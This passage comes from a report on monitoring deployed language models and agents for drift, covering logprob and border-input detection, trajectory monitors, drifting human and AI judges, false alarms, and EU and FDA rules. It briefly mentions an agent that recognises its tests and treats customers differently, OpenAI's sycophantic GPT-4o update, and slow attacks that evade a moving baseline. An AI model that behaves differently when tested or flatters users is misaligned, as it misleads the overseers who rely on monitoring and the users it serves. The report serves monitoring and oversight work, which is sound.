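### Logprob tracking

A much cheaper method looks at the probabilities a model assigns to the candidates for a single token. Some APIs report the logarithms of the highest probabilities, known as *logprobs*. These show how close the alternatives came to being picked, so they reveal far more about whether the model has changed than the chosen token alone.

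Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x" as the prompt and ask for one token in reply. They repeat this N times in each of two periods and compare the logprobs. Even an unchanged model returns slightly different values each time, because of the rounding effects that shared servers cause, so they average the values for each token. If āᵢ is the average logprob of token i in the first period, b̄ᵢ its average in the second, and n the number of different tokens that appear, the test statistic is

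S = (1/n) × Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

Suppose three tokens have average logprobs of −0.5, −1.5 and −2.5 in the first period, and −0.7, −1.2 and −2.6 in the second. The differences are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, so S is 0.2. APIs return only the top 5 to 20 tokens, so a token may appear in one reply but not in another. When a token is missing from a reply, Chauvin and colleagues assign it the lowest logprob in that reply, since its true value can't be higher.

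They use a *permutation test* to find out whether 0.2 is more than chance. They pool the replies from both periods, split them at random into two groups of N, and recalculate S, repeating this many times. If the model has not changed, the S from the real split should be typical of those from the random splits. The p-value is the share of random splits that give an S at least as large as the real one. The test doesn't require any assumption about the shape of the distribution.

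Chauvin and colleagues compared their method with model equality testing and a benchmark of 100 multiple-choice questions on abstract algebra. They tested the methods on 58 altered versions of each of five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They made the versions by training the model slightly further, removing some of its weights, or adding random noise. Each method used ten replies per prompt from each model. A detection score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

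| Method | What it sends each time | Detection score (95% interval) | Yearly cost of hourly sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | One letter | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Algebra benchmark | 100 questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 25 prompts, with replies of 50 tokens | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The costs are for one endpoint (a particular model at a particular provider) at GPT-4.1 prices. Logprob tracking is over 1,000 times cheaper than model equality testing and over 2,000 times cheaper than the benchmark. Its overall lead in detection over the benchmark is less certain, because the intervals overlap. It was much better at detecting very small changes, such as a single step of further training. It reliably detected the removal of one weight in 1,024, while the benchmark was reliable only once one in 16 had been removed, and model equality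 testing only once half had. All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA, a form of training that makes much smaller changes to a model.

Chauvin and colleagues surveyed 189 endpoints from ten providers, sending each one a query every hour. Each hour they compared the latest 24 replies with the 24 before. Because they didn't know when the models had really changed, they reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means that a typical token's probability rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7, so this strict rule probably missed many changes that the laboratory test would have caught.

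Even so, it found the 37 suspected changes mentioned earlier, on 29 endpoints from seven providers. That is about one per endpoint every 14 months. Thirty-four of the suspected changes affected models with public weights, which users might expect to be the most stable. It found none on the 19 OpenAI endpoints.

### Something changed, but what?

Logprob tracking cannot identify the cause of a change, because new weights, a new system prompt and a different kind of chip can all shift logprobs. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius would not give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

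The size of S is also a poor guide to whether users should care. In one case the reported tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because the provider made a superficial change to how it converts tokens to text. Conversely, a provider could shorten long answers at busy times without affecting the first token. For the refund shop, an alarm from logprob tracking is therefore a reason to run its 200 requests that day instead of waiting for the end of the week, but not a good reason to switch the agent off.

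Many APIs don't support the method. Of the 710 endpoints that answered a test query through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, 23% returned logprobs. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which makes each query more expensive.

A follow-up, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), avoids the need for logprobs. It relies on prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice, which its authors call *border inputs*. At very low temperatures, a tiny change to the model breaks the tie. With two candidate tokens whose raw scores differ by g, the probability of the leading one at temperature T is

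p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

If g is 0, each token appears half the time. If an update raises g to just 0.01 and T is 0.001, the leading token appears 99.995% of the time. For an ordinary prompt with a g of 2, the leading token appears practically every time both before and after the update, so the same update would not show up in the output.

To find border inputs, the tester sends short random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that get more than one answer. The tester then samples each one 50 times as a baseline and later checks it with three new queries. If a prompt has two equally likely answers, all three queries will agree 25% of the time by chance, so Chauvin and colleagues use five prompts together. All five prompts would show such agreement by chance only about once in 1,000 checks.

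On a similar set of altered models, this method reached a detection score of 0.9 at $2.20 a year. An adapted version of model equality testing scored 0.61 at that price and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. In a 23-day trial on 53 endpoints, the method found eight lasting changes. One matches a public record that the provider Together AI redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion on 29 January. This is better confirmation than was available for the 37 changes in the earlier study, though the causes of the other seven remain unconfirmed.

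### Watching the steps

An agent's mix of decisions can stay the same even when the way it reaches them changes. Narayanan and Nagaraj give the example of an agent that still approves 73% of credit applications but now does so for different reasons, which an attacker might exploit. To detect this kind of drift, a monitor has to compare trajectories.

*Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) applies the MMD distance to sequences of actions, using one similarity score for the mix of actions and another for their order, much as Rabanser and colleagues do. Suppose a refund agent always confirmed receipt before paying, but after an update it pays first in half its runs. The mix of actions is unchanged, so the distance for the mix is zero. If the score for order is 1 for identical sequences and 0 otherwise, the distance for order is 1 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. The method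 can also give more weight to differences near the end of a run, on the grounds that an agent may reasonably explore at first but should have settled on a course by the end.

The experiments used real runs of agents that repaired software, transformed data and called functions. Some runs had reworded instructions, and others had changed surroundings, such as renamed variables in the code or added decoy tools. Comparing trajectories revealed far more inconsistency than comparing success rates, and agents that coped well with rewording often failed when the surroundings changed. The experiments compared different versions of a task and did not follow an agent over months. The same calculation would work on runs from January and June, but how well it detects drift between dates has not yet been shown.

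Their separate test for final outputs is less useful for detecting drift because it checks whether an agent is perfectly consistent, not whether it has become less consistent. An agent fails the test if its runs disagree even once.

A monitor can also compare a run with the task that the user authorised. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) presents one called RGE, which checks at each step whether the agent is still within its role, pursuing the goal, and relying on proper evidence. A language model turns each step into structured notes, and fixed rules convert the notes into three deviation scores that accumulate over time, so an auditor can see which score raised the alarm. Because the baseline is the authorised task, RGE detects goal drift within a run, but it would also flag an agent that had behaved badly from its first day.

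He and colleagues first tried to detect drift from single steps, using attacks in which every action involved a legitimate tool. The best of nine measures had a detection score of 0.73. Scoring whole trajectories for role, goal and evidence raised this to at least 0.97. In the main tests, which used computer tasks, financial documents and medical records, the complete monitor achieved an F1 score above 93% on all three with the two larger language models. But they constructed the drifting examples themselves as violations of role, goal or evidence, which gives an advantage to a monitor that checks for exactly those three things. The monitor did less well when an agent only appeared to make progress or carried on after the task was done.

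Narayanan and Nagaraj's own monitor turns an agent's written reasoning into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The average vector over approved test runs is the "Golden Path", g. If p is the average over recent runs, drift is one minus the cosine of the angle between them:

D = 1 − (g · p) / (‖g‖ ‖p‖)

D is 0 if the two point in the same direction. To set the alarm level, the operator repeatedly draws two random samples from the approved runs and records how large D gets by chance. The samples must be the same sizes as in real use. With 500 approved runs and 100 recent ones, the sampling noise is proportional to 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012. Splitting the approved runs into two halves of 250 gives only 0.008, so the alarm level is too low. In the simulation, an operator who made this mistake flagged unchanged agents in the highest risk tier about 90% of the time instead of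 the intended 5%.

Narayanan and Nagaraj tested the monitor on simulated agents, using vectors of random numbers instead of data from real reasoning, and added a large shift to represent drift. With matching sample sizes, the monitor correctly classified all ten unchanged agents and all seven that had drifted. Like Rath's stability index, it has been shown to work only on drift that its designers defined.

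| Monitor | Baseline | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Raj and colleagues | Runs of the original task | Real agent runs, with deliberate changes to the task |
| He and colleagues | The authorised task | Benign runs, and drifting ones that they constructed |
| Narayanan and Nagaraj | Approved past reasoning | Simulated vectors only |

### After the alarm

When the shop's CUSUM chart passes 12 in week seven, the first step is to repeat the probes, in case the alarm was chance. By the earlier formula, confirming a fall as small as one percentage point, from 97% to 96%, in a fresh comparison takes about 5,300 runs of valid requests on each side, which costs about $160 per side at three cents a run.

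The shop can then look for the cause by changing one layer at a time. It can run the current model with January's system prompt, run the current prompt with an older model snapshot if the provider still offers one, or send the same requests through both the website and the API. If the approval rate recovers with the old prompt, the new prompt probably caused the drop. The shop can also check which requests changed. Ten extra refusals spread over 100 requests suggest a general shift, but if all ten come from repeats of the same two requests, that suggests the agent is misapplying a particular rule.

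Finally, the shop has to decide whether the change matters. At 96%, the agent wrongly refuses 40 of the shop's 1,000 valid requests a week, up from 30. Staff can handle 50, so the drift is real but tolerable for now. If the shop accepts 96% as the new normal, it should still keep January's results, because three more falls of the same size, each accepted the same way, would take the agent to 93%.

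## When does a monitor report drift that is not there, or miss drift that is?

A monitor can report a change in an agent that has not changed, or miss a change in one that has. Larger samples reduce the mistakes that come from chance, but not those that occur because the people or models grading the answers have changed their standards, or because the monitor does not measure the behaviour that changed.

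### People who become harder to please

If users' ratings of a chatbot fall, the chatbot may have got worse, or the users may have come to expect more. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) separated these explanations with data from Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two models, and votes that one is better, that they are tied or that both are bad. The site hides the models' names until after the vote.

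The study covers 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024. It includes only pairs of models that should not have changed, because each was either a dated snapshot or had published weights. Chen and colleagues compared votes on the same pair over time, so the better models that kept joining the site could not change what people were judging.

Within the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month; the average share was 17.1%. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. The share rose between the two periods in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

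People's choices between the two answers were steadier. In 2024, "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month, while the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat. That model should have started winning more or less often if either model in the pair had got worse, and the results should have moved towards 50–50 if voters had become careless. The stronger model's share had fallen in the first months of the data, when few people voted, so the ranking was stable only from about the end of 2023.

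Other changes could also have produced more "both are bad" votes, so Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis in ways that should have weakened the trend if one of them was responsible:

| Possible cause | Check | Rise in points a month |
|---|---|---|
| Harder prompts | Adjust for language, subject and difficulty | 1.63 |
| Harder prompts | Use only easy, single-message English prompts | 1.30 |
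| Changes in how companies ran the models | Use only dated OpenAI and Anthropic snapshots | 1.41 |
| Changes in how companies ran the models | Use only models whose answers stayed the same length | 1.16 |
| Changes to the website | Compare votes only between one redesign and the next | 1.03–2.61 |
| Different voters | Compare each voter with themselves | 1.90 |
| Different voters | Compare each voter's verdicts on the same pair | 2.30 |

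Newcomers also became stricter over time. With each month, their first recorded vote on a given pair became 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad". Seeing a strong model in one comparison did not make a voter harsher in the next, which suggests that standards rose slowly as people got used to better AI. New models seem to have improved only about as fast as these standards rose. A typical model on the site in August 2024 had an expected score of 78% against one from May 2023, yet the share of all votes that were "both are bad" was 19.4% in the first month and 20.6% in the last.

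There is strong evidence that verdicts became harsher, but weaker evidence about why. The quality of the models on the site rose almost in a straight line with time, so its effect cannot be separated from that of anything else that grew over the same months. Only 8 of the 40 models checked had stable answer lengths, and the trend was smaller among them, so changes in how companies ran the models may explain part of the trend. "Both are bad" votes jumped by almost nine points during a surge in traffic in the last week of the data, which is too sudden for gradual adaptation. Without that week, the main estimate is 1.56.

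The data are also more than two years old and come from one website, whose visitors chose to compare chatbots. Chen and colleagues identified voters by network address, so several people in an office may count as one voter, and one person who votes at home and at work may count as two.

Experts' ratings also vary over time. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart, without telling them that it would reappear. On a scale from 0 to 10, a single researcher's score had to change by about 4.4 points to be distinguishable from ordinary inconsistency. The average score rose by 0.44, which could be chance. Between the two rounds, Zhang and colleagues tuned an AI system to the researchers' first ratings. Its new ideas scored better, but the gain disappeared after adjusting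 for each researcher's change on the repeated idea. That change was itself uncertain, so the study doesn't establish whether the system improved.

### Subtracting the change that all models share

A monitor can use unchanged reference models to correct for shifts in raters' standards. Chen and colleagues measured the trend for each of the 18 unchanged models that had at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. "Both are bad" votes rose significantly for 17 of them, by an average of 1.40 points a month across all 18, so a company watching only its own model would usually have concluded that the model was getting worse. They then subtracted from each model's trend the monthly change estimated from pairs that did not include that model. This reduced the average trend to 0.19 points a month, though three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall.

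The refund shop could do the same by regrading saved replies, as a tester does when a written standard changes. Suppose reviewers reject 15% of the agent's replies in January and 23% in June. The shop has also been mixing a set of saved January replies, unlabelled, into the reviewers' work, and the rejection rate for those replies has risen from 14% to 20%. So six of the eight percentage points come from stricter reviewers, and two from the agent or the requests it receives.

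Saved replies are a better reference than frozen models. A frozen model still has to answer new prompts, so subtracting its trend removes the effect of harder prompts along with the effect of stricter voters. Saved replies keep the prompts fixed too. But if customers' needs have grown, the corrected figure does not show that the service no longer satisfies them. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend publishing both the raw and the corrected figures.

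### When the grader is an AI model

Many companies use a language model as the judge because it is cheaper than human reviewers, but the model's provider may update it. Target, the American retailer, runs a monitor that asks OpenAI's o3 to score product recommendations from 1 to 10. In *MOSS*, Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues (2026) warn that the model behind the endpoint the monitor calls could change without notice. They had tuned the scoring prompt to o3, which scored 0.836 at detecting bad recommendations. With the same prompt, GPT-5 scored 0.528, where 0.5 is guessing.

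Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested the common belief that newer judges are stricter by having old and new versions of several models score the same research proposals. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, but Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5.

How to respond depends on what has changed. If the new judge mostly scores everything higher or lower, the operator can estimate the shift and correct for it. Doing this for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 reduced the share of proposals they put on opposite sides of the pass mark from 33% to 19%. If the new judge ranks proposals differently, no single correction works, and the operator has to keep the old judge or rescore the old work with the new one. Gemma 4, for instance, scored weak proposals lower than Gemma 3 did and strong ones higher. An operator should not use a judge like Mistral Small 3.2, which gave 93% of proposals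 the same score while writing a specific justification for each.

Zhang and Yang estimate that about 200 trial scores on reference items are enough to distinguish these cases. They set the thresholds after seeing much of their data, so the procedure needs more testing. The reference items should resemble the work the judge will grade, because the Mistral judge that failed on proposals could still distinguish good code reviews from bad ones.

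Asking one judge several times does little to correct its mistakes. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* by Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), taking the majority of five votes from the smallest judge raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because the judge tended to repeat its errors. Yang and colleagues also found that, in one of their experiments, the program recorded a vote for answer A whenever it could not read a first-round verdict, and did not count how often this happened. With such a program, an update that changed only the layout of the judge's replies could look like a change in the quality of the answers.

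#### Did the product change, or the judge?

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a way to tell whether the product or the judge has changed. The operator keeps a set of answers with human scores, called anchors, and regularly has the current judge score them again. A worse product cannot affect these old answers, so if their scores move, the judge has changed. If the product monitor and the anchor check both raise an alarm at about the same time, the operator blames the judge, because its scores feed the product monitor.

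Li tested this by replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash. With 200 anchors and one rescored for every five new items, the method detected the switch in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 anchors and one rescored for every 20 items, it detected the switch in only 4 of 60 runs on each. Too few anchors can also lead to the wrong diagnosis. When Li simulated a much stricter judge, the product monitor reacted before the smaller anchor set did, and the method attributed the change to the product in 98 of 120 runs on the first dataset. In 48 of those 98, only the judge had changed, so a company that trusted the result might have withdrawn an update that was working properly.

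Anchors cannot reveal every problem with a judge. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged judge can stop agreeing with people when the cases change. A judge that was reliable on English refund requests may grade Spanish ones poorly and still give the old English anchors the same scores. To detect this, people have to grade some recent cases.

### False alarms from too many tests

Suppose the shop tracks 50 independent measures, such as approval rates for different products, and tests each one weekly at the 5% level. If nothing has changed, it will get an average of 2.5 false alarms a week (50 × 0.05), or 130 a year. The chance of at least one in any given week is 92% (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), so staff will soon learn to ignore the alarms.

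The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each measure must pass a 0.1% threshold. The chance of any false alarm in a week falls to about 5%, but real changes become harder to detect. In the earlier calculation, 680 runs per period gave an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 90% to 85%. At the 0.1% level, that chance is about 31%, and the shop would need roughly 1,480 runs per period to bring it back to 80%. The shop may do better to choose a few important measures in advance and use the others only to investigate alarms.

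Small samples can cause constant false alarms even when few measures are monitored. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data that did not drift, with an alarm whenever the population stability index (PSI) passed 0.2. The alarm went off on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on an average of 1.6 days with 200, and almost never with 300 or more. This happens because chance alone produces an average PSI of about (number of categories − 1) / (number of records), if the baseline is large. With ten categories and 50 records, that is 0.18, close to the alarm level. Singh also reports that the Bonferroni correction reduced false alarms from other tests, but the paper's detailed results show the same counts with and without it.

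Testing one measure repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm, much as testing many measures does. Li ran an ordinary significance test at the 5% level after every new observation of an unchanged judge, and it raised a false alarm in 75% of runs. The 5% limit applies to a single test at a time fixed in advance, and each further test adds another chance of a false alarm.

Li's alternative is a betting test. The monitor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and, with each new observation, bets that the judge has changed. Li sets the odds so that, if nothing has changed, the stake stays the same on average. The probability that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the operator checks. Li needed ten bets, one for each direction of change in each of five scoring criteria, and wanted a total false-alarm risk of at most 10%. The alarm therefore went off when any stake reached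 100 (10 / 0.1). In the same comparison, this test gave false alarms in 3% of runs.

#### Real changes that are not faults

Some alarms correctly detect a change that does not matter. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of monitoring methods, notes that shifts in the data may not affect a model's performance. For example, if more customers start writing from their phones, their messages may get shorter without making refunds any harder to decide.

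A medical model can even appear less accurate because doctors act on its warnings and prevent the outcomes it predicted. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Suppose it flags 100 patients, 50 of whom would develop the problem without treatment. Doctors treat them all and prevent 30 of the 50 cases. Only 20 of the 100 warnings now appear correct, although the model was right about 50.

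One remedy is to withhold the model's predictions for a few randomly chosen patients and measure its accuracy on them. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* warns that this may put those patients at risk once doctors depend on the model. A shop whose agent screens refund requests can run such an experiment much more safely, for example by paying a few randomly chosen requests that the agent flagged as fraudulent and checking whether the parcels arrive.

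### Drift that the monitor misses

An average can hide serious harm to a small group, as with the Claude Code bug that affected only resumed sessions. Li's monitor does not flag drops of up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, to allow for noise. If scores for one of six equally common topics drop by 0.3, the overall average drops by only 0.05. In Li's tests, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline confined to one of them, while a monitor that tracked each topic separately did. At Target, an error affected rarely bought items in a few product categories, and Nesen and colleagues think overall click and sales figures could easily have hidden it. But tracking every group separately means more comparisons, so an operator has to accept more false alarms, collect more data or track only the groups that could suffer real harm.

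A probe set that once covered a system's main uses can also become incomplete as those uses change, even if nobody alters the set. When OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, it was researching emotional reliance but had not made this part of its release tests. The company later wrote that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier.

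A monitor that compares recent scores with a longer moving average can miss slow drift, just as week-to-week comparisons can. Target's monitor gives a warning if the average score over the past 7 days differs from the average over the past 30 by at least one point. The midpoints of these two periods are about 11.5 days apart, so if scores fell by 0.03 points a day, the gap would settle at about 0.35 and never trigger the warning, even though scores would be 2.7 points lower after 90 days. A monitor with a fixed baseline and the same one-point limit would give a warning after about five weeks. Nesen and colleagues also recommend regularly rescoring a fixed set of items, though mainly to detect changes in the judge.

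Someone who understands the monitor could exploit this weakness. *Q-TRACE* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks on quantum encryption systems, notes that a gradual enough attack can evade a moving baseline, and keeps a fixed one to catch it eventually. But harmless ageing of the equipment also shifts measurements away from the fixed baseline over time, which makes real attacks harder to distinguish.

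Some detectors move the baseline only after an alarm. The detector in *What Changed?* (2026) then replaces its reference data with data from after the change. This helps it find the next change, but the operator should keep the original data for the same reason that the shop keeps its January results. Each restart also adds another chance of a false alarm, so with a 5% limit for each stretch of monitoring, the risk over the system's lifetime can exceed 5%.

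An agent that recognises its tests may keep passing them while it treats customers differently. Sending the same 200 requests at the same hour every week makes the tests easier to recognise, especially if the agent keeps notes.

### Safeguards and what they cost

| Mistake | Safeguard | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter reviewers look like a worse agent | Mix unlabelled saved replies into their work | Takes reviewers' time |
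| A new AI judge looks like a worse agent | Have it rescore answers that people have graded | Misses problems with new kinds of case |
| Many or repeated tests give false alarms | Choose a few measures in advance and use a test designed for repeated checks | Takes longer to detect small changes |
| Successful action makes predictions look wrong | Withhold action in a few random cases | May be unethical where the stakes are high |
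| An average hides a harmed group | Track vulnerable groups separately | Needs more data |
| The probes omit a new use | Add cases from recent requests and complaints | Makes old and new results harder to compare |
| A moving baseline absorbs slow change | Keep the original baseline too | Harmless changes also build up |
| The agent recognises its tests | Recheck a random sample of real decisions | Requires human work |

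Random rechecks matter most when nobody would otherwise see the mistakes. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that AI has cleared without them, because hospitals report too few incidents for those reports to be a reliable check. The refund shop already rechecks 100 real decisions a week. If it finds no mistakes in 300 decisions over three weeks, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of decisions are wrong (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), provided the agent did not change during that time.

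The thresholds need testing as well. Nesen and colleagues chose Target's thresholds by judgement and have not yet measured how quickly they detect drift or how often they give false alarms. The shop can measure both for its own monitor by running it on an unchanged copy of the agent and on a copy with a deliberate fault, such as an instruction to refuse all returned gifts. If gifts make up 1% of valid requests, this fault lowers the approval rate only from 97% to 96%. The shop's CUSUM chart would take about five weeks to detect that drop, while a separate count of gift returns would reveal the fault in the first week.

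## What must follow when a system changes, and can outsiders check?

The refund shop monitors its agent because it chooses to. For some other systems, the law requires monitoring or a new assessment after certain changes, and a voluntary code adds further commitments:

| Rule | Who must act | Trigger | What they must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, monitoring | Provider of a high-risk system | Release of the system | Collect and review evidence about its performance for as long as it is in use |
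| EU AI Act, substantial modification | Whoever makes the change | An unplanned change that affects compliance or the system's purpose | Assess the system again |
| EU code of practice | Signatories with the most powerful general-purpose models | A change that materially weakens their case that the model is safe enough | Send the EU's AI Office an updated report |
| US medical device law | Manufacturer | A significant change outside a plan the regulator has authorised | Apply for authorisation again |

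The refund agent probably falls under none of these. In the EU, *high-risk* systems are mainly those with certain listed uses, such as screening job applicants, and those that serve a safety function in regulated products, such as medical devices.

### Monitoring under the EU AI Act

The *provider* of a system develops it, or has it developed, and releases it under its own name. A *deployer* uses the system in its work. The provider is responsible for post-market monitoring, which the Act defines as everything a provider does to collect and review experience from a system's use so that it can identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. The Omnibus left this definition unchanged, and it appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

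Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them throughout their lifetime and check that they still meet the Act's requirements. One of these requirements, in Article 15, is that a system's accuracy and robustness stay consistent over its life, which is the closest the Act comes to requiring intra-agent consistency. The Act doesn't specify how often to test or how large a change requires action, so providers decide both in a monitoring plan. Deployers, who have a smaller role, must monitor how the system operates and tell the provider about risks.

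Providers must also report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Slow drift may never lead to such a report. If a hospital's sepsis model gradually misses more cases, more patients may die, but doctors will struggle to attribute any one death to the model.

That amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moved the Act's main dates. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

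| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the European Commission to publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a template |
| 2 December 2027 | The main requirements begin for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | The main requirements begin for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

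The monitoring duty may already apply, because Article 72 is outside the chapter that the Omnibus postponed. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* gives 2 August 2026 as the date when monitoring and incident reporting began to apply to AI in certain regulated products. How this works in practice is unclear, because the postponed rules include those for deciding which systems are high-risk.

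Systems released before the Act's high-risk rules take effect are mostly exempt. A hiring tool released in November 2027, for example, will be covered only if the company makes "significant changes" to its design after the rules start. This gives companies a reason to describe their changes as small. A tool that nobody updates can also escape the monitoring duty indefinitely, even though data drift and concept drift can make it worse.

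### Which changes call for a new assessment?

Before releasing a high-risk system, a provider carries out a *conformity assessment* to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. The system needs a new assessment if it later undergoes a *substantial modification*. This is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan for in the original assessment, and that either affects whether the system meets the requirements or alters its intended purpose.

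A deployer or other company that makes the modification becomes the system's provider and takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must cooperate with the new provider, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's summary of the deal behind the amendment. The European Parliament and Council also made failure to cooperate punishable by fines.

In practice, it is hard to tell which changes count as substantial modifications. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, imagines a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. Its HR department starts using the tool to decide on promotions too, feeds it attendance and performance records, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. If the original assessment did not anticipate these changes, they probably amount to a substantial modification.

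It is less clear whether smaller changes require reassessment. The HR department might retrain the tool on the past year's applications, which could shift its accuracy for some demographic groups. The department might also lower the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's settings page, without changing the code or training data. Or the vendor might replace the underlying language model with a newer one. In each case, the need for reassessment depends largely on what the first assessment covered, so a provider that describes its planned changes broadly will need fewer reassessments later.

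The definition of a substantial modification applies to the whole system, so a new system prompt could count as one even if the weights stay the same. But the provider has to know whether the change affects compliance before it can tell whether it must reassess the system. A provider that tests narrowly, as Anthropic did before it limited the length of Claude Code's replies, can sincerely conclude that it doesn't need to reassess.

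Assessing systems one at a time can also miss how a change to one affects another. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to set how readily it raises an alarm afterwards. The first vendor recalibrates its model under a plan it declared in advance, so the change is probably not a substantial modification. If, for example, the first system used to label 200 of every 1,000 patients high-risk and now labels 150, the other 50 get looser alarm thresholds, which the second vendor set with the old scores in mind. The alarm system may therefore miss more emergencies, although nobody has modified it.

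General-purpose systems raise a further problem because they have no original assessment to compare with. A company that builds a CV-ranking tool on a chatbot's API becomes the provider of a high-risk system, since it has given the chatbot a high-risk purpose. It is less clear whether an employer becomes a provider if its HR staff ask an ordinary AI office assistant to compare two candidates. Schnurr warns that a low threshold could turn many deployers into providers. That concern is reasonable, but companies that sell or use such assistants have an interest in a high threshold. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among those that gave support or input to the series in which Schnurr's paper appeared.

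### Approving changes in advance

US medical device law lets manufacturers settle some of these questions before they arise. A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since the end of 2022, the law has also allowed the FDA to authorise a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, their benefits and risks, and how it will test and release them. It can then make those changes without applying again.

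For the sepsis model, a plan might allow retraining twice a year on recent patients. The manufacturer could release a new version only if it caught at least 80% of cases and wrongly flagged no more than 12% of patients without sepsis, on both old and recent records. Retraining could then correct for the virus in the earlier example, which raised wrongful flags from 10% to 25%. The test needs recent records because a model could pass on the old ones without having learned anything about the virus. Extending the model to children would still require a new application.

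Mirto and colleagues report that the FDA's guidance on these plans is final, while its guidance on managing AI devices over their lifecycle is still a draft. Even final FDA guidance is not binding, but an authorised plan has legal force because a significant change outside it needs new authorisation.

The EU's exemption for planned changes is similar, but for most of the listed high-risk uses the provider does its own conformity assessment, so it can decide how much change to plan for. The FDA can reject a plan that is too broad. Neither approach works well if a product depends on someone else's language model, because a manufacturer cannot plan for changes its supplier doesn't disclose.

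### When the model is the same but its behaviour is not

Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties under the AI Act since 2 August 2025. The EU's voluntary code of practice sets out one way to meet those duties. Its safety commitments cover models powerful enough to pose *systemic risk*, meaning a risk of large-scale harm to society. A signatory must update its report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, if it has reason to believe that its case for accepting the model's risks has been materially undermined. The code's examples of possible causes include further training, new tools and more computing power for each answer.

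*Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report by the European Commission's digital policy department (DG CNECT), explains that companies signing the code must also assign four responsibilities internally: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. They must give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. Naming these people in advance should make a warning less likely to go unanswered, but it does not determine how large a change must be before they act.

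The word "materially" leaves that decision largely to the company. The Commission has given a number for a different question. As a guide, a company that modifies another developer's model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Abraham and Bucknall point out that this threshold is mainly about fine-tuning and does not cover many of the changes companies make to a deployed system. A new system prompt or a routing rule that sends some requests to a weaker model uses no training compute, yet either can change what users get more than a round of training would.

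### Can outsiders link a model to its tests?

Abraham and Bucknall examined whether outsiders can confirm that a published safety test describes the model they are using. Their Silent Updates Scorecard, from August 2026, has 29 questions on topics such as version names, change logs, the retirement of old models and safety evaluations. They scored nine companies that offer their own models through an API: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21.

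The average score was 16.4 out of a possible 37 points, or 44.4%. OpenAI received the most points (23) and Meta the fewest (8). Cohere had the highest percentage, 62.9%, because it has no comparable chatbot, so the questions about chatbots did not apply to it.

The companies published a good deal about their models but offered little that would let anyone verify it:

| What the company does | Companies |
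|---|---|
| Gives models dated or otherwise versioned names | 9 of 9 |
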